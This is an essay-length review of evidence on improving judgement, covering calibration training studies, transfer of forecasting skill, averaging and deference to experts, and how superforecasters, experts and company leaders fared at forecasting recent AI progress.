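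The analysts' average bias across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1. They appeared almost perfectly calibrated only because too much confidence on one task cancelled out too little on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not make them better at telling how much they knew. This is plausible because the course warns much more about overconfidence than underconfidence. Lower confidence would also explain why beginners like those in Muehlhauser's class appear to improve so fast.

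The study had no control group, so we can't be certain that the course caused the changes. Intelligence analysts may also be unusual, because earlier research had found their forecasts underconfident. A general push towards caution may help someone who is clearly overconfident. But people would benefit from finding out which way they err before taking a course like this, and they may err in different directions on different tasks.

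Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had a more encouraging result. In their American college football forecasting tournament, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour and used generic material, yet it modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The result comes from comparing students matched on similar characteristics, which is weaker evidence than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups. The researchers called it only a "proof of concept". The app they tested may not have been Calibrate Your Judgment.

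*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) is the closest test of Greenberg's scoring. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. People in a second group also saw their scores under the Practical rule and learned at the end of each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved compared with a control group that got no feedback. More open-minded people were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others as they went along.

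Martin and Mandel tested the scoring rule on a single kind of question, whereas the app mixes subjects and includes ranges. The app also has enough questions for many hours of practice, according to *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments*, an online exercise built around it. More time, or the chart of results at each level of confidence, might help where the scores alone did not. But feedback should be easier to use when people repeat one task, because what they learn from one answer applies directly to the next. This and the modest football result make it doubtful that an hour or two with the app will do much for most people, though it is easy to try.

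### Does the skill carry over?

Misha Yagudin raised a broader objection in a discussion with Todd, asking why Todd thought judgement could improve in general. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a skill carries over to a task much like the one practised, from far transfer, in which it carries over to a very different task. Yagudin had looked through reviews of research on cognitive training, including chess, music and working memory training, and concluded that far transfer was rare or perhaps nonexistent. He found one exception, a review of studies on learning to program.

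Yagudin acknowledged that the people 80,000 Hours advises might be unusually reflective and so respond better to training. But he read a 2015 study by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, as finding almost no effect, and he took this as very weak evidence against that possibility. He still expected broadly useful skills such as probabilistic reasoning and clear writing to help people make decisions.

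Todd agreed that transfer was a worry. His best guess was that some calibration and forecasting skill would carry over, though he had less evidence than he would like. He added that his argument didn't depend on far transfer. He regarded forecasting as one part of good judgement, so someone who got better at forecasting through practice would also improve their judgement.

This is a fair answer to the research on chess and music, since neither skill is part of making a good grant. But it assumes that forecasting is a single skill, so that practice on one type of question helps with others. AI Impacts reports some support for this within geopolitics, where people who were accurate about one region or time span tended to be accurate about others. The football study offers broader support, because the students practised on generic material before forecasting games. However, Kelly and Mandel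 found that analysts who improved more on ranges did not improve more on true-or-false questions, even though both were about city populations. With only 20 questions of each type, chance could have hidden a weak link between the two, but a strong general skill should have shown up.

Muehlhauser himself warned against overestimating how general forecasting ability is. One of his examples avoids most of this problem by having people practise on their own work. Royal Dutch Shell gave its geologists files on past drilling sites with the results removed, and asked them to estimate the chance of finding oil at each one. They reportedly became very well calibrated about new sites. By 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff had begun something similar by attaching probabilities to the results of their own grants, but Muehlhauser admitted that they had not yet put much effort into making sure anyone could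 check the predictions later.

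## Whose judgement to trust on long-range questions and AI

Todd thinks judgement matters most where people get little feedback, but the best-tested ways to improve it depend on feedback. Someone trying to reduce existential risk may need forecasts decades ahead, and hardly anyone has a track record of making those well.

### Forecasts of ten years or more

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined how accurate forecasts made at least ten years in advance had been. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of these forecasts, considered scoring some himself, and commissioned a new study, but found it hard to learn much from any of these efforts.

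Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. The new study found two sources, but neither gave figures for exactly 2000. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration or resolution. And there was usually no simple method to compare them with, such as extending the past trend, so a high success rate might only mean the questions were easy.

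Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for only one to six months ahead. In an earlier project he asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. People sometimes cite that project as evidence that expert accuracy declines towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser agreed that accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

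Open Philanthropy has since built up its own forecasting record. By March 2022, its staff had attached 2,850 predictions to grants and marked 743 of them true or false (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Their mean Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They were fairly well calibrated, except that events they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, and there were only eight such predictions. Their resolution was just 0.037, compared with 0.09 for Forecaster B in the earlier example, who said 80% or 20% and was right eight times out of ten. One possible reason Prieto mentions is that grantmakers write most of their predictions in seconds or minutes.

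Predictions that looked further ahead were about as accurate as the rest, but only 13% looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed hard. Prieto also warns that people usually scored their own predictions and that the scored predictions were not a random sample. Many predictions were about whether a grantee would hire staff, whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and similar matters, so even perfect scores on these would not show that a grant had made a catastrophe less likely.

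### Averaging

Todd advises people to look for other people's estimates and sometimes use them in place of their own. Suppose that three people put the chance of an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, a mean of 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which scores 0.16. For any set of forecasts f with average f̄, and an outcome o of 1 or 0,

mean of (f − o)² = (f̄ − o)² + mean of (f − f̄)².

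The left side is the mean of the individual scores. The right side contains the score of the average forecast and a measure of how much the forecasters disagree, which is 0.06 here. Disagreement can't be negative, so the average forecast's score is always at least as good as the mean individual score.

The average need not beat most of the individuals, though. If the three had said 90%, 90% and 0%, the average would again have been 60%, and two of the three would have beaten it. In practice, averages often do beat most people. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters.

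The accuracy of an average also depends on which forecasts go into it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap small enough to be due to chance, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

These bots make it easy to get a second opinion. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds, including conditional questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Grantmakers ask a conditional question when they want to know how much a grant would change a project's chances.

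### The case for deferring

Todd recommends *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) for more on balancing one's own views against other people's. Lewis goes much further than Todd, arguing that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. On most subjects, this means believing whatever the experts agree on, and having little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

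Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either, and should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because each is as likely as the other to be wrong. Adam already took the shape of the leaves into account when he said 80%, so even if it seems decisive to him, counting it again would give it too much weight.

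Lewis adds that larger groups should do better still. If people's guesses scatter around the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the error of one guess. But this assumes that people's errors are independent. If any two people's errors had a correlation of 0.25, averaging a hundred guesses would only halve the error.

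When experts know more, Lewis thinks one should move most of the way to their view, just as someone with a sundial should trust an atomic clock. He warns against assuming that a simple argument refutes them. Economists, for example, know the argument that a minimum wage destroys jobs, which may seem obvious to a beginner, and they still disagree about the policy. People who point out experts' biases also need to answer "How are you better?"

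Todd makes an exception for private information, such as what people know about their own careers. Lewis is more suspicious of people who think they have private evidence on a question experts study, because the experts may already know about it and consider it weak. He suggests making the evidence public and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

Lewis acknowledges a danger in everyone deferring. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60% but Adam stays at 80%, and then Charlie, who would have said 40%, averages his view with theirs. He gets 60%, but the average of the three original opinions is 53%, because Beatrice's new figure already includes half of Adam's. In the comments on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Claire Zabel called this point essential and thought Lewis had underemphasised it. People can avoid the problem by reporting what they would think on their own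 separately from what they believe after hearing others. This also lets them follow Todd's advice to keep the average informed without having to act on their own view.

Another commenter simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly the group approached the right answer. Yet any one person did best by copying the average, unless the others were already basing about 78% of each guess on it. The simulation was unpublished and its results depended on its assumptions, but it shows how deference can help each person while harming the group.

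Zabel also thought that someone who corrects for common biases can often beat the experts. In another exchange there, Lewis replied that confident dissent makes sense only if expert groups fail fairly often and outsiders can reliably tell when. He thought the record of the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, was poor apart from "one big win (re. AI)". Others in the discussion thought it was strong. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of the essay, asked what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty.

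Someone who accepts Lewis's argument still has to decide who the experts are. On AI, they might be machine-learning researchers, superforecasters or the people who run AI companies, and these groups have given very different answers.

### Finding people with good judgement

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, describes a way to choose whom to trust in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). He thinks people have to take nearly all their beliefs on trust, but he recommends occasionally investigating a question as if one trusted nobody. He picks a small part of a subject, studies it until he can keep up with the experts, and sees who reasons well about it. He then trusts those people more on the rest of the subject.

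His main example is the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria. He read the standard review of the evidence and many of the original trials. In some trials, staff visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do today. The last trial ended in 2001, and none tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. He also found that some "data" showing that nets reduced malaria were estimates from a model that assumed they did. The case for nets held up fairly well, which he says is unusual for such investigations.

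This method can help with long-range questions because it doesn't require waiting to see what happens. But it takes a lot of work, and Karnofsky admits that he can misunderstand the part he has studied, or overlook someone who understands the subject well but not that part. It also tests how well people reason about existing evidence, which may differ from how well they foresee events.

Todd advises spending time with people who have good judgement, though he cites no research for this. Following the advice requires some such method for recognising them. In *Good judgement and its components*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect the advice to work. He says people learn little about rules of thumb from writing, because it rarely conveys when a rule applies or how much weight to give it. He suggests asking people with good judgement about decisions that seem surprising, and getting feedback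 from someone who knows the situation well.

He also warns that rules of thumb can keep spreading after they have stopped being useful if nobody checks them against experience. This is especially likely in fields with little feedback. People who learn from each other may also make the same mistakes, in which case averaging their opinions would help little. Those who follow Todd's advice would benefit from learning from several groups that disagree with each other.

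### How forecasters did on AI

AI is a useful test of whom to trust because it matters a great deal to the people Todd advises and has produced many checkable results in a short time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

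Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. These are his formal forecasts:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
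| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by end of 2026 | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

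He was more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks and still far too low. On revenue he may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%, whereas adding the same two points again would only bring it to 12%. An hour of trivia questions wouldn't fix mistakes like these, but Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both at the end of 2025.

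AI solved a famous mathematics problem sooner than Todd and most of the experts surveyed had expected. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the problems. Someone following Lewis's rule in 2024 would have asked these researchers and been wrong by almost thirty years, although Lewis never claimed that experts are always right.

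Todd judges company leaders generously. He writes that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Of the five prominent predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. Three of the four misses were by company leaders, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But a small selection of the most attention-grabbing predictions is bound to look bad, and marking each one right or wrong treats a delay of a few months the same as a delay of a few decades.

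The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described extremely rapid progress, and it also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the scenario's authors estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. It was still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Company leaders and the scenario's authors knew the field well, but they already expected AI to advance quickly, so a period of fast progress was bound to make their forecasts look good.

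### Expertise or forecasting skill?

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison of experts and superforecasters, since both groups answered the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
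| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

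The tournament's climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' lead. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about technology rather than greater knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

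The results of AI forecasts were also different in an earlier period. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who became more sceptical of fast progress as a result would have done worse in the following years.

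Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

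This is what one would hope to see from people who are good at updating, but both groups may still have been too slow. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and one model had passed three hours before the survey closed. Superforecasters were able to catch up because AI produced new results every few months, whereas someone who underestimates an existential risk may get no such correction.

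The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views of long-term risk to trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-term risk, so picking the most accurate forecasters would not have shown how worried to be. The accuracy scores are based on only 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly. More answers will arrive in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
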